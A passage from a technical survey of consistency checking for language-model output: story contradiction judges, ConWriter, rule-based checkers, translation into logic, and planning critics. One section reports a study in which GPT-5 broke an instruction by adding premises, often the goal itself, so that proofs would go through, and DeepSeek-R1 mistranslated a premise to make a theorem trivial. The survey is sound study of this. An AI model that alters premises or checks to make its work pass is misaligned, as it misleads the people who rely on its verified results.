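These detectors date from 2024 and early 2025. The scores may also slightly understate their ability, because some of the original stories contained plot holes. Human reviewers checked supposed false alarms and found that 8 of 37 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 4 of 17 from o3-mini were real plot holes. Sclar and colleagues removed those cases before computing the final scores.

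More recent judges appear to do better. In *When Stories Evolve*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write interactive stories of up to 20 steps, with a fixed procedure choosing the player's actions. Three language models then judged whether each step contradicted the story so far. To count a contradiction, a judge had to identify the earlier fact and the conflicting claim, and confirm that nothing in the story explained the change. The majority verdict matched human labels for 85.7% of 120 stories (95% interval 81.3% to 90.1%). The sample excluded stories for which any judge had answered "uncertain", so agreement is probably lower on harder cases.

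The six frontier models in this test wrote 3,024 stories under twelve set-ups. The judges agreed that 464 of them, about 15%, contained a contradiction. The judges disagreed with people at a similar rate, 14%, so the true share could be noticeably higher or lower. But the differences between models were large. GPT-5.6-sol had the highest average consistency score, 99 out of 100, meaning that an estimated 99% of its stories were still free of contradictions at a typical step.

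Of the frontier models' stories that went wrong, 56% had their first contradiction after step 10, so a test that stopped there would have missed them. The most common cause the judges agreed on was a conflict about time.

### ConWriter, scene by scene

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConWriter*, describe a system that resembles the 2021 loop but works on whole scenes and repairs them instead of drawing new ones. It runs on top of an existing language model and needs no training. The procedure goes as follows:

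1. The system divides the task into scenes and sets up two memories. The static memory holds what should never change, such as the premise, the rules of the world, the characters' attributes and the style. The dynamic memory holds events, the current state of people and objects, relationships, times and unresolved plot threads.
2. Before each scene, ordinary code selects the relevant entries from memory, using fixed filters, a preference for recent events and a limit on the number of entries.
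3. The system lists the scene's preconditions, its postconditions and any forbidden changes. It then confirms that the memory supports the preconditions.
4. The language model drafts the scene. Its prompt includes the conditions, the selected memories and reminders of mistakes that this particular model tends to make.
5. A check counts the violated conditions and looks for broader errors in the timeline, characters, facts, common sense and style. The draft passes if no blocking violation remains.
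6. If it fails, the language model rewrites only the sentences at fault. Its instructions include the broken condition, the evidence, and what it must leave alone. The check then runs again, up to a fixed number of attempts.
7. Once a scene passes, the system extracts the changes it made to the story world and adds them to the dynamic memory, after confirming that they do not conflict with it. A scene that never passes stays out of both the memory and the story.

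Suppose Daniel is meant to give Mary the apple in the next scene. The preconditions are that Daniel has the apple and that Mary is with him. The postcondition is that Mary has it afterwards, and a forbidden change might be that Daniel leaves for the patio. The 2021 system could pass a sentence that didn't mention the apple, but in ConWriter a scene without the handover fails its postcondition.

A separate monitor estimates how uncertain the model was about each sentence. It uses token probabilities if they are available, and otherwise a rough substitute based on vocabulary and punctuation. A high uncertainty score cannot make a scene fail, but it gives the scene a larger budget for checking and repair.

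Li, Yang and colleagues call the method "lightweight neuro-symbolic" control. Its symbolic part consists only of the memory's fixed fields, the retrieval rules, the lists of conditions, the count of violations and the rule that only accepted scenes may change the memory. A language model writes and repairs the prose. The hardest step is deciding whether a page of prose makes "Mary has the apple" true. The paper omits its prompts and describes no constraint solver, and a solver could not take prose as input, so this judgement must be made by a language model or by cruder text processing. ConWriter therefore cannot guarantee, as a sound checker would, that an accepted scene is consistent even with the facts in its memory.

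### From densities to counts

Li, Yang and colleagues tested ConWriter on the first five ConStory-Bench prompts from each of the four tasks, 20 in all. They set minimum lengths of 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 words and used Qwen3.5-Plus, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-nano as base models. The judge was again o4-mini, running the benchmark's own procedure. Using a separate judge is an improvement on the 2021 story scores, which came from the same checker that had filtered the text. But ConWriter checks for much the same categories of error as the judge, so the two may miss similar errors.

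ConWriter reduced CED by 51% to 87% in every setting except GPT-5.4-nano at 3,000 words, where direct generation had no detected errors. With only 20 stories per setting, these percentages can be based on very few errors. One error in a story of $w$ words adds $10{,}000/w$ to that story's density and a twentieth of that to the average, so readers can work out the number of errors from the published averages.

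For Qwen3.5-Plus at 3,000 words, CED fell 79%, from 0.1657 to 0.0352, but both methods made one error in twenty stories. Multiplying the two figures by 20 gives 3.31 and 0.70, which correspond to one error in a story of about 3,000 words and one error in a story of about 14,200 words. The whole reduction comes from the length of the story in which ConWriter made its error, which was almost five times the required minimum.

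The table shows the same calculation for every setting. The counts are estimates based on each task's average story length, and the larger ones could be off by a few.

| Base model | Minimum words | Errors, direct | Errors, DOME | Errors, ConWriter | Reported change in CED, ConWriter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 3,000 | 1 | 6 | 1 | −79% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 6,000 | 6 | 6 | 1 | −82% |
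| Qwen3.5-Plus | 12,000 | 8 | 8 | 5 | −51% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3,000 | 10 | 5 | 1 | −87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6,000 | 11 | 5 | 4 | −54% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12,000 | 16 | 18 | 8 | −51% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 3,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 | none |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 6,000 | 3 | 2 | 2 | −78% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 12,000 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −59% |

Across all nine settings, the total falls from about 57 errors to about 23, so ConWriter seems to help. Most of the gain comes from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which drops from about 37 errors to 13. GPT-5.4-nano had almost no errors to correct. Its reported 78% at 6,000 words is a change from three errors to two, and ConWriter's two were in unusually long stories.

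The densities are reasonable because a longer story offers more chances for error, but a density based on one error mostly reflects where that error happened to fall. ConWriter also far exceeded the requested length in several settings. With Qwen3.5-Plus and a minimum of 12,000 words, its continuation stories averaged 22,000.

The group also tried ConWriter with GPT-5. Errors fell from two to one at 3,000 words, but ConWriter did not reliably finish at 6,000 or 12,000 words. When the check found many violations, GPT-5 sometimes left them in place, or fixed them but missed the required length. Li, Yang and colleagues suggest that repeated corrections distract the model from the length requirement.

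#### What the ablations show

The group tested which parts matter by removing them one at a time, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 3,000 words. The full system had a CED of 0.13. It rose to 0.75 without the dynamic memory, 0.68 without the structured checks and 0.55 without the uncertainty monitor. By the same conversion, the full system made one error and each reduced version made about ten.

The comparison is not entirely fair, because the reduced versions wrote stories about twice as long, averaging 6,700 to 7,700 words against 3,600. It is fairer to use the full system's results at the 6,000-word minimum, where its stories averaged 6,800 words and contained about four errors in total. The full system still does better, with four errors against ten, but the gap is much smaller than the original one against ten.

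It is also odd that the monitor seems to matter nearly as much as the memory, since the monitor cannot reject anything and only changes how much checking and repair a scene gets. With 20 stories per version, the differences between the three reduced versions are too small to rank the parts.

#### The cost

Li, Yang and colleagues measured token use on five continuation stories per model. ConWriter used about 3 times as many tokens as direct generation with Qwen3.5-Plus, 8 times with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 13 times with GPT-5.4-nano. GPT-5.4-nano, which had the largest increase, also had the fewest errors to remove. Nobody compared ConWriter with a simpler method that uses the same number of tokens, such as writing several complete stories and keeping the one in which a judge finds the fewest contradictions.

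### Records that nobody enforces

DOME, the other system in the table of counts, also plans and keeps a memory. It revises its outline as the story develops. It stores facts from finished chapters as linked entities and relations, and retrieves these facts before writing more. It does some analysis of conflicts, but unlike ConWriter it does not require each scene to meet a list of conditions.

DOME's results are poor for such an elaborate system. In the ConWriter tests, it had a higher CED than direct generation in four of the nine settings, and its total of about 52 errors was close to the 57 for direct generation. With Qwen3.5-Plus at 3,000 words, it made six errors, compared with one for the model alone. Wan and Chen, using a different judge, found that DOME raised CED from 6.2 to 9.6 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 5.4 to 6.9 for GPT-5.6 Luna, with much lower scores for writing quality.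 Li, Yang and colleagues suggest that strong models already plan and keep track of a story fairly well by themselves, so a loosely controlled pipeline can add more noise than help.

In *When Stories Evolve*, Chen and colleagues tested memory in a more controlled way by running the same stories with and without it. After each step, a language model listed the lasting changes to the story world, and a rule-based program applied them to a structured record. The record was included in the prompts for later steps but could not block a step that contradicted it. For the frontier models, adding the memory changed the consistency score by 0.3 points, with an interval from −1.3 to +2.0, so there was no clear benefit. It also reduced the share of planned steps that the systems completed by 14 points, largely because a failed memory update could end a story early. The models could see the full text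 of the story with or without the memory, so these results are not evidence against memory in stories too long to fit in a prompt.

Wan and Chen designed their system, NstAgent, for that situation. It writes one chapter at a time from an outline and a record of the characters, past events and plot promises still to be fulfilled. The prompt leaves out earlier chapters, but the model can search and reread them and correct mistakes. At 10,000 words, NstAgent lowered CED from 6.2 to 4.5 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With GPT-5.6 Luna, its CED was 4.9, slightly worse than the 4.6 from a plain summary that the model rewrote after every chapter. Wan and Chen report that NstAgent's consistency held up as stories grew to 100,000 words, the more relevant test for this kind of system.

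An exact checker is possible if the story is a formal plan instead of prose. Wang and Kreminski (2025), in *Can LLMs Generate Good Stories?*, asked language models to plan a short spy story in which an agent has to collect the right items, get past the guards and kill a mastermind. The models chose every action from a fixed list with stated preconditions and effects, so a logic solver could check each step without interpreting prose. GPT-4o produced a valid plan in 13 of 30 attempts on its own, and in 29 of 30 when the solver carried out each action and explained any that were impossible. The solver also reported the updated state of the world after every action, so the gain did not come only from rejecting bad steps. The reasoning model o1 succeeded in all 30 attempts without the solver.

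## Where translation and hand-written rules fail

Unlike the solver for the spy stories, a checker for ordinary prose depends on a translation from English and on rules about everyday life. Either can be wrong even when the solver works correctly.

### Omissions and additions

The checker's verdict can be wrong because the fact extractor misread a sentence, a rule is missing, or a rule is too strict. Let $\Gamma$ be the recorded facts and rules, and $\varphi$ the facts in a new candidate. A checker that tests consistency accepts the candidate if the statements in $\Gamma \cup \{\varphi\}$ can all be true together. Adding a statement to a contradictory set never removes the contradiction, so an extra fact or rule can only turn an acceptance into a rejection, and a missing one can only turn a rejection into an acceptance.

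| Fault | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The extractor misses a fact | "His uncle Robert" becomes "None" | False acceptance |
| The extractor invents a fact | Tracy's friend Tom becomes her husband | False rejection |
| A rule is missing | Nothing stops a dead character from playing hide-and-seek | False acceptance |
| A rule is too strict | A stepfather can never be an uncle | False rejection |

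Many misreadings replace a true relation with a false one, so the checker can keep rejecting true sentences and accepting false ones. For example, if the extractor reads "Tracy's sister Ann" as "Tracy's daughter Ann" and the sentence passes, the checker will from then on reject sentences that call Ann Tracy's sister and accept sentences that call her Tracy's daughter.

Nye and colleagues report that the extractor "worked well" on the family stories but give no error rate. It was bound to miss some facts, because GPT-3 received each sentence without the rest of the story and could not work out whom a pronoun referred to. The examples in its prompt so parse "He loved spending time with her" as "None". A sentence such as "His uncle took him to the zoo" would probably get the same parse and pass the check, whoever the uncle was.

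The paper's list of accepted kinship words has a gap too. It leaves out "child" and "sibling", the two words that appear most often in the prompt's sample parses, and the checker ignores any word not on the list. This is probably a mistake in the printed list, since the checker caught errors that depend on parents and children. In a working system, a gap like this would be hard to notice because the only symptom is that more sentences pass the check.

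### A stepfather who is also an uncle

In *Hamlet*, Claudius is the brother of Hamlet's dead father, the old king, and has married Hamlet's mother, Gertrude. The 2021 family rules make this impossible:

1. Claudius is Gertrude's husband, and Hamlet is her son. Both facts come from the story.
2. Hamlet is therefore Claudius's child, because a spouse's child is one's own.
3. Claudius is therefore Hamlet's parent, by the inverse rule.
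4. The old king is also Hamlet's parent, and Claudius is his brother. The story provides these facts too.
5. Claudius is therefore Hamlet's uncle, because a parent's brother is an uncle.
6. Claudius therefore cannot be Hamlet's parent, because no uncle is a parent.

Steps 3 and 6 contradict each other. The faulty rule about grandparents would also cause errors in this family, even before the second marriage. If the story introduces Claudius as the king's brother, even without using the word "uncle", the checker will reject every sentence in which he marries Gertrude, provided the extractor reads it correctly. Drawing more sentences from the proposer would only lead to a different plot.

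The same reasoning led the checker to reject the sentence about Allan and his uncle Robert. Robert is married to Allan's mother, Marie, but no sentence calls him Allan's father. He could be the brother of Marie's late first husband, like Claudius in *Hamlet*. The rejected sentence was therefore possible, and rejecting it amounted to assuming that such families are rare. That assumption was reasonable for a four-sentence story about a fishing trip, though it would lead to mistakes about *Hamlet*. Readers generally preferred the checker's replacements.

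Without the rule about a spouse's children, the checker would accept Claudius, but it would also accept Uncle Robert. The play explains the odd relationship, but the fishing story does not. A programmer could add a separate relation for stepchildren, or make the rule a default that the text can cancel. The extractor would then have to recognise the sentence that cancels it, which moves the difficulty from the rules back to the translation.

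Nye and colleagues point out that explicit constraints are at least "easier to identify and correct" than whatever a neural network has learned. That is true of this one-line rule. But the finished story omits the rejected sentences, so someone has to read them separately to discover that the rule is at fault.

#### Lies, flashbacks and unreliable narrators

The 2021 checkers also treat every sentence as a true report about the present. In *Hamlet*, the court believes a snake killed the old king, but his ghost later tells Hamlet that Claudius poisoned him. A checker that had recorded the snake as the cause of death would reject the ghost's account, which the plot depends on.

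Flashbacks cause a different problem. Suppose Daniel is in the garden with the apple, and the next sentence is "That morning, Daniel had gone to the patio." The apple program has no command for past events, so the likely parse is `go(Daniel, patio)`. The program accepts it and moves Daniel and the apple to the patio. If Daniel then drops the apple, the program will reject a correct sentence in which Mary picks it up in the garden and accept a wrong one in which she finds it on the patio.

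The checker mishandles time in the family stories as well. It cannot represent the end of a marriage, so after a divorce it would count a woman as the parent of any children her former husband had with someone else.

A more detailed record could include the time of each fact and who asserts it. It would then place the flashback's events in the morning and list the snake only as something the court believes. But the extractor would have to get each detail right, often from a verb's tense alone, and someone would have to write rules for which facts persist over time. An unreliable narrator is even harder to handle, because a reader may not learn until the last page which statements were false.

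Nye and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. Because someone has to build the world model by hand, they recommend tracking "just a few critical variables", such as the scheduling constraints in a team's plan. They also say that in a more complex domain the extractor might need more examples than fit in its prompt. They hope future systems will learn the world model automatically.

### Getting a model to write the state

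Dong, Martin and Callison-Burch (2022), in *CoRRPUS*, took a step in that direction by having a language model keep the record itself. They used Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code. Its prompt defined Python classes for characters and objects, listed who and what was in the story, and included one worked example. Codex then wrote code to update the record after each sentence. The group tried three versions of the prompt on 1,000 of the bAbI questions about the location of an object:

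| Prompt | What Codex had to write | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Comments only | Direct changes to the record, under each sentence | 67.0% |
| Specific functions | A small function for each sentence | 78.7% |
| Abstract functions | Calls to ready-made functions such as `go` | 99.1% |

GPT-3 scored 56.5% with one example in plain English, and Codex scored 57.8% with the same prompt, so the gains did not come simply from switching to a model trained on code. The last row suggests that most of the errors came from writing out the effects of each action. When Mary walks to the garden with a football, Codex has to write in the first two versions that Mary is in the garden and remember that the football is there too. The ready-made `go` function moves whatever the person is carrying, so Codex only has to choose the function and fill in the names.

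The best score therefore came from the version with rules written by people, as in the 2021 system. Codex was better at translating than at writing consequences. The 2021 system's perfect score on 200 questions is not clearly better than 99.1%, since a system with that accuracy would get all 200 right about one time in six.

The order changed on harder material. The Re3 test has 50 pairs of story premises that contradict each other, with a story written for each premise. The system must decide whether a given story contradicts a given premise. Dong and colleagues had Codex record each character's appearance, occupation, gender, age and relations three times, and kept the majority answer. An NLI model then compared each attribute in the story's record with the premise. For example, it should flag a contradiction if a character has blue eyes in the premise and brown eyes in the story.

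They scored the systems by ROC-AUC, the probability that a system rates a randomly chosen contradictory pair as more likely to be contradictory than a randomly chosen consistent one. Guessing gives 0.5. The prompts scored 0.751 with comments, 0.794 with specific functions and 0.704 with abstract functions, compared with 0.684 for the best earlier method and 0.52 for GPT-3 alone. Even the best prompt would get about one in five such comparisons wrong. The ready-made abstract functions helped least, probably because eye colour has no consequences to work out. They only set a value, so they made the code longer without reducing the reasoning Codex had to do. Each result comes from a single run on a small test, so the smaller gaps may be noise.

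The user still has to decide what to track. If the prompt asks only about appearance and occupation, Codex will not record that a character has run out of bullets. Dong's master's thesis, *COTTAGE* (2023), discusses this problem in AI Dungeon, a text adventure game run by a language model, where a player with an empty gun could keep shooting. Dong had GPT-4 write the game as code and used CoRRPUS to update its state during play. Human evaluators found the games more consistent and more flexible.

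### World models that run but do not match

Language models can now write the whole world model, including its rules. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) tested how well five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, could turn written descriptions of situations into stochastic games. A stochastic game formally lists the players, the possible states, each player's available actions, the probability of each outcome and what each player can observe.

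The group had written reference versions of nine simple games. Each language model attempted each game three times, for a total of 135 attempts. A strict mechanical audit, which included checks that probabilities added up to one and that every action led somewhere, passed 134 of them. Only 28 of those 134 matched the reference exactly. The average structural score was 0.37, where 1 is a perfect match, and the median was 0.18.

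The main error on these games was added structure, most clearly in the models Claude Opus 5 produced. All 27 were valid, but on average only 14% of their structure had a counterpart in the reference. One game's description ruled out inventing new bid amounts, but Claude Opus 5 allowed bids of 0, 1, 2 and 3 and produced a model with 101 states.

An extra rule in a story checker leads to false rejections because it forbids something. These additions would mostly have the opposite effect, because an extra action or outcome adds to what the model permits. For example, a checker built on the invented bids would approve a plan that the real game forbids.

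Some of the mismatches are not mistakes. Djaffal and colleagues found that the choice of game affected the score more than the choice of language model. Average scores by game ranged from 0.10 to 0.63. They argue that when five separately prompted language models all depart from the reference on the same game, the most likely explanation is that the description allows several reasonable formalizations. One author may treat "waiting for the other player" as a separate state, while another may fold it into the state before. Both formalizations can be sound, but the score penalises the difference. When the group tested the scoring method on hand-written models, one scored only 0.68 because it divided the situation more finely than its reference.

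This explanation is convincing for differences in detail, but not for the invented bids, which the description explicitly excluded. The low scores are best read as a measure of how much the models vary, with an unknown share of real errors. This variation matters because a checker's verdict depends on which version it gets. Even with identical prompts and the randomness setting at zero, only 4 of the 45 combinations of language model and game matched the reference in all three attempts.

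In more open-ended situations, such as decisions about scarce resources, only 104 of 135 attempts were valid, and four of the five language models mostly left out expected structure instead of adding it. In a third set of scenarios, Djaffal and colleagues changed the country named in the description. In one, an office robot receives an anonymous complaint about a manager, with no evidence. Llama 3.3 wrote an eight-state model for India in which the robot could go from analysing evidence to taking action in two steps. For a version labelled "USA (Native American)", it wrote a chain of 16 states. Each version is a single sample, and they have not yet had people judge whether such differences are justified.

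An automated checklist of what each model should contain and avoid missed most of this. All 135 attempts at the nine games passed it, including those that shared almost no structure with the reference. The group did not test how the differences would affect a planner or checker that used the models.

### Is the translation faithful?

Systems that translate a whole problem into logic face the same difficulty more directly, because the solver has only the translation to work with. *Logic-LM* (2023) states that the reasoning is sure to be faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". *LINC* (2023) found that handing the logic to a theorem prover improved results in nearly every setting it tested. LINC's mistakes also differed greatly in kind and frequency from those of a model reasoning step by step in English, so the two methods might be useful checks on each other.

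These systems check whether a conclusion follows from the premises, which reverses the effects of omissions and additions. A missing premise makes a true conclusion unprovable, and an invented one can make a false conclusion provable. Contradictory premises are especially dangerous because, in standard logic, any conclusion follows from them. The 2021 checker, by contrast, would reject every candidate if its record were contradictory, a failure that is easy to notice.

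Reports of how well language models translate conflict. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025) proposes a new way of testing and finds that conversational models, including o3-mini and two Qwen3 models, translate individual sentences well and with a real grasp of their logic. On the other side, *Advancing Natural Language Formalization to First Order Logic with Fine-tuned LLMs* (2025) describes a common mistake with sentences like "A pineapple is a fruit with spiky skin." The word "a" makes it look like a statement about one pineapple, but it is about all of them:

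$$\forall x\,\big(\text{pineapple}(x) \Rightarrow \text{fruit}(x) \land \text{spiky}(x)\big)$$

If a translator wrote only that some pineapple is spiky, a story checker would accept a story with a smooth one. The same work found that step-by-step reasoning sometimes led a model to overwrite an initially correct translation.

#### What contracts leave unsaid

In longer texts, an inference can seem valid but depend on an unstated assumption, a problem that skill with single sentences does not solve. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) worked with clauses from real non-disclosure agreements. One clause allows the recipient to use information only "for the purpose for which it was disclosed". A lawyer might well infer that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement, but this requires the extra assumption that the agreement states the purpose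 of the disclosure. When the researchers relabelled an existing dataset by strict logic, 109 labels changed, 71 of them from "follows" to "neutral". Two annotators using the strict definitions still agreed only 81% of the time.

The group then had five language models translate the clauses into logic for Z3. With every model, Z3 missed valid conclusions more often than it accepted invalid ones. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it missed valid conclusions in 21.5% of cases and accepted invalid ones in 1.1%. Missing premises would produce this pattern. The translations also added content that was not in the text. For example, one translation of a duty to return materials on request added permissions and a clause about obligations that outlast the contract.

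After three rounds of repair, the Z3 solver still could not use 29% of the translations into code from Llama 3.1 8B or 24% of those from DeepSeek-V3.2. It could use all of those from Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Wang and colleagues also had each language model predict Z3's answer from the logical formulas without running Z3. All five scored higher than the solver itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 83.0%, compared with 74.5% for Z3. Part of the gap comes from counting unusable code as wrong. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, leaving out that code raises Z3's accuracy from 60.3% to about 64%, close to the language model's 65.3%. But the language models also gave definite answers where Z3 returned "neutral" on the same formulas. This happened in 15% of cases for GPT-OSS-120B and more often for the others. The readable names in the formulas probably let the models fill in information the logic had left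 out. Such answers may be right, but the solver does not guarantee them.

#### Valid proofs from the wrong premises

Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, looked for a more troubling fault, in which a model distorts the translation to make a proof succeed. They had GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translate 303 logic problems from English into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and write the proofs. They found no systematic cheating when one model did both jobs in a single pass. When the models could choose their answer freely, between 94% and 98% of their definite answers were right. When told to prove a particular answer that was wrong, the models usually reported failure, even after a hint that a literal translation might not be enough.

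The result changed when the group split the work into two stages, with instructions not to alter the translation once proving began. GPT-5 added premises in 107 of 909 runs. In more than half of the cases the group analysed, the added premise was the conclusion it was supposed to prove. A program can catch this by comparing the premises before and after the proving stage.

DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever changed the premises at the second stage, but some of its translations were already wrong at the first. One problem stated that the United States had won the most medals in Tokyo and asked whether it had won the most at the last summer Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it stated the conclusion, after writing in its reasoning that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". The answer was right and the proof was valid, but the translation left out the step linking Tokyo to the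 last summer Olympics. Comparing the two stages could not reveal this error, and a language model acting as judge also missed it.

The 2021 design is partly protected against this kind of fault because people wrote its rules in advance and the extractor receives a sentence with no instruction to reach a particular verdict. A system that writes its own rules, or repeats the translation until a candidate passes, loses that protection.

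#### Translating there and back

In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) tested translations without a correct version for comparison. A language model translates a rule into logic, the logic back into English, and that English into logic again. Z3 then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. On 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 produced equivalent formulas for 45% to 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law. Diagnosing and repairing the faulty step raised this to between 79% and 95%.

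A disagreement does not prove that the first translation was wrong, since the error may have occurred in the translation back. Some of the rules that were hard to repair needed a term that the formal vocabulary lacked, and others had nested "and" and "or" conditions or limits that depended on another quantity. Exceptions were a particular problem. When a rule suspended a duty under some condition, the English version could restate the exception as a positive requirement, and the second formula then reversed its meaning.

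Matching formulas do not prove that a translation is right, either. In the gender-neutral family rules, "Bob is Joe's father" becomes a statement that Bob is Joe's parent. Translating that statement back into English and then into logic again produces the same formula, even though "father" has been lost. Amrollahi and colleagues looked for such losses by using an NLI model to compare the original English with the version translated back from logic. The model flagged about 16% of the rules whose formulas matched and 29% of those whose formulas did not. NLI models are unreliable on legal text, so some of those flags are probably false alarms.

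## Planning tests: an outside checker against a model that checks itself

Planning avoids much of the trouble with translation because researchers can state a planning problem in a formal language from the start. A program can then test any proposed plan exactly, so planning is a good way to find out whether a language model can check its own work or the slow system has to be separate from it.

A planning problem consists of a starting state, a goal, and a list of actions with preconditions and effects, like the commands of the apple program. In Blocksworld, the most common test, a hand rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. Suppose block B sits on block A, and the goal is to have A on B. A valid plan lifts B off A, puts B on the table, picks up A and stacks it on B. A plan that starts by picking up A is invalid, because the hand can only lift a block with nothing on top of it.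 VAL, a standard validation program, replays a plan step by step and accepts it only if every precondition holds and the final state meets the goal. On such problems it accepts every valid plan and rejects every invalid one, so $t = 1$ and $f = 0$.

### Critics that report errors

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that language models "cannot, by themselves, do planning or self-verification". They compare a language model to System 1 and propose a design called LLM-Modulo, which pairs the model with outside checkers, or critics:

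1. The language model receives the problem and writes a plan.
2. A translation step, often another call to a language model, puts the plan into the form that each critic needs.
3. The critics test the plan. Hard critics check correctness, as VAL does, and soft critics assess style or preferences. A soft critic may itself be a language model.
4. A controller combines the critics' error reports into a new prompt.
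5. The model writes another plan. The loop ends when every hard critic accepts the plan or the budget runs out.

The 2021 loop deletes a rejected candidate and generates another from the same text. In LLM-Modulo, the next plan can depend on what was wrong with the last one. Feedback from the critics may indicate only that the plan failed, or it may identify one error or all of them. Some critics can also suggest a repair. People help write the formal rules and clarify the user's request, but they don't take part in the loop, partly because someone who repeatedly prompts a model may steer it to the answer without noticing.

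Kambhampati and colleagues concede that a classical planner, a program that searches for a valid plan, can be orders of magnitude more efficient on problems it can handle. But a planner needs the whole problem written in its own formal language, while a critic only has to test one aspect of a finished plan. They compare the critics to specialists planning a NASA mission, each of whom can at best report "no objection" from their own point of view.

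### Travel plans with and without critics

Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, tested the design on four scheduling tasks. Travel planning requires a full itinerary with flights, meals and rooms. Trip planning requires ordering visits to several cities connected by direct flights. The other two tasks are planning meetings with friends around a city and finding a time that is free in several calendars. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt and the percentage solved with critics over up to ten rounds, a limit the group set because of cost.

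| Task | Problems | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 180 | 2.8 → 15.0 | 8.3 → 23.9 | 4.4 → 25.0 |
| Trip planning | 1,600 | 6.2 → 12.1 | 3.4 → 40.0 | 39.4 → 47.0 |
| Meeting planning | 1,000 | 32.8 → 51.9 | 49.1 → 59.8 | 57.1 → 69.5 |
| Calendar scheduling | 1,000 | 36.9 → 61.6 | 56.1 → 83.3 | 72.9 → 88.8 |

The critics came from the benchmarks' own grading code, so the same rules both filtered and scored the plans, as in the 2021 family stories. This matters less here because the rules, such as the requirement that a flight exists, largely define the task. Still, someone planning a real trip wouldn't have this grading code. Gundawar and colleagues also had GPT-4-Turbo write the critics, and after minor corrections these worked as well as the originals.

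Some of the gains may come from correcting the format of answers rather than from better planning. The first critic rejects any answer that the grading code cannot read. This may explain part of GPT-4o's jump from 3.4% to 40% on trip planning, since it scored lower than the smaller GPT-4o-mini when each worked alone. The critics helped much less on the hardest trips, which had ten cities. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from solving 8 of 200 problems to solving 15, and GPT-4o-mini solved none with or without the critics.

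### Error reports against plain redrawing

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested whether the error reports themselves helped by comparing them with asking again using an unchanged prompt. They gave GPT-4 100 problems each from the Game of 24, graph colouring, Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld. In the Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, no two connected points may share a colour. Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with misleading names for the actions and properties, which makes no difference to VAL. Every column after the first shows results with an exact outside checker, with up to 15 attempts unless the heading gives another number.

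| Task | One attempt | Redraw | Redraw, 25 attempts | "Wrong, try again" | First error named | All errors named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 28% | 42% | 36% | 38% | n/a |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 40% | 44% | 38% | 37% | 34% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 68% | 72% | 60% | 87% | 83% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 9% | 14% | 10% | 8% | 6% |

Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback matters little and that most of the gain comes from having enough guesses and a sound checker. The results on three of the four tasks fit this conclusion. In Blocksworld, however, the model solved 27 more problems when the feedback named the first error than when it only rejected the plan, a gap too large to be due to chance. If every Blocksworld problem had a 40% chance of success on each draw, 15 draws would solve nearly all of them. Redrawing solved only 68, so the chance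 must have been much lower for many problems, and naming an error evidently helped with some of these.

Gundawar and colleagues also found that, on calendar scheduling, GPT-4o-mini did consistently worse when told only that the proposed time didn't work than when given a full report of the errors. Naming one error worked about as well as naming all of them. Reports are probably most useful when they point to a small change, such as moving one meeting or one block, and less useful in graph colouring, where correcting one clash can easily create another.

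Feedback also makes prompts longer. If the original prompt has $L$ tokens and each failed attempt adds $d$ more, the model reads

$$nL + d\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

tokens in $n$ rounds, compared with $nL$ for plain redrawing. Because the extra cost grows with the square of the number of rounds, 25 plain redraws may cost less than 15 rounds with feedback. Another option is to remove choices that the critics have ruled out. For travel planning, Gundawar and colleagues deleted unsuitable rooms from later prompts, which raised GPT-4o's success from 21% to 36%.

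### A model as its own critic

An outside checker would be unnecessary if the model could find its own errors. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) tested this on 100 Blocksworld problems. GPT-4 solved 40 in one attempt, 55 when a second call to GPT-4 criticized each plan, and 88 when the plan validator VAL checked them instead. As its own critic, GPT-4 approved 92 final plans, 38 of which were invalid.

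The paper reports that GPT-4 wrongly approved 84% of invalid plans (38 of 45), but this overstates how lenient it was because the count includes only the final plan for each problem. The loop stops at the first approval, so the count leaves out most of the invalid plans that GPT-4 rejected. The system wrote 348 plans in total, an average of 3.48 per problem, and rejected 256 of them. If nearly all of the rejected plans were invalid, GPT-4 approved about 13% of the invalid plans it saw. The rate would be higher if it had also rejected many valid ones. Stechly and colleagues, who extended this work, give a rate of 19% for 500 Blocksworld plans and found that GPT-4 accepted 85% of valid plans.

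With those rates and a 40% chance of success per attempt, a filter could reach at most about 75% if all problems were equally hard. The self-critic reached only 55%, most likely because problems differ in difficulty, as they did in the unit-test experiments. GPT-4 kept writing new plans for the hard problems, and each invalid plan was another one the self-critic could wrongly accept.

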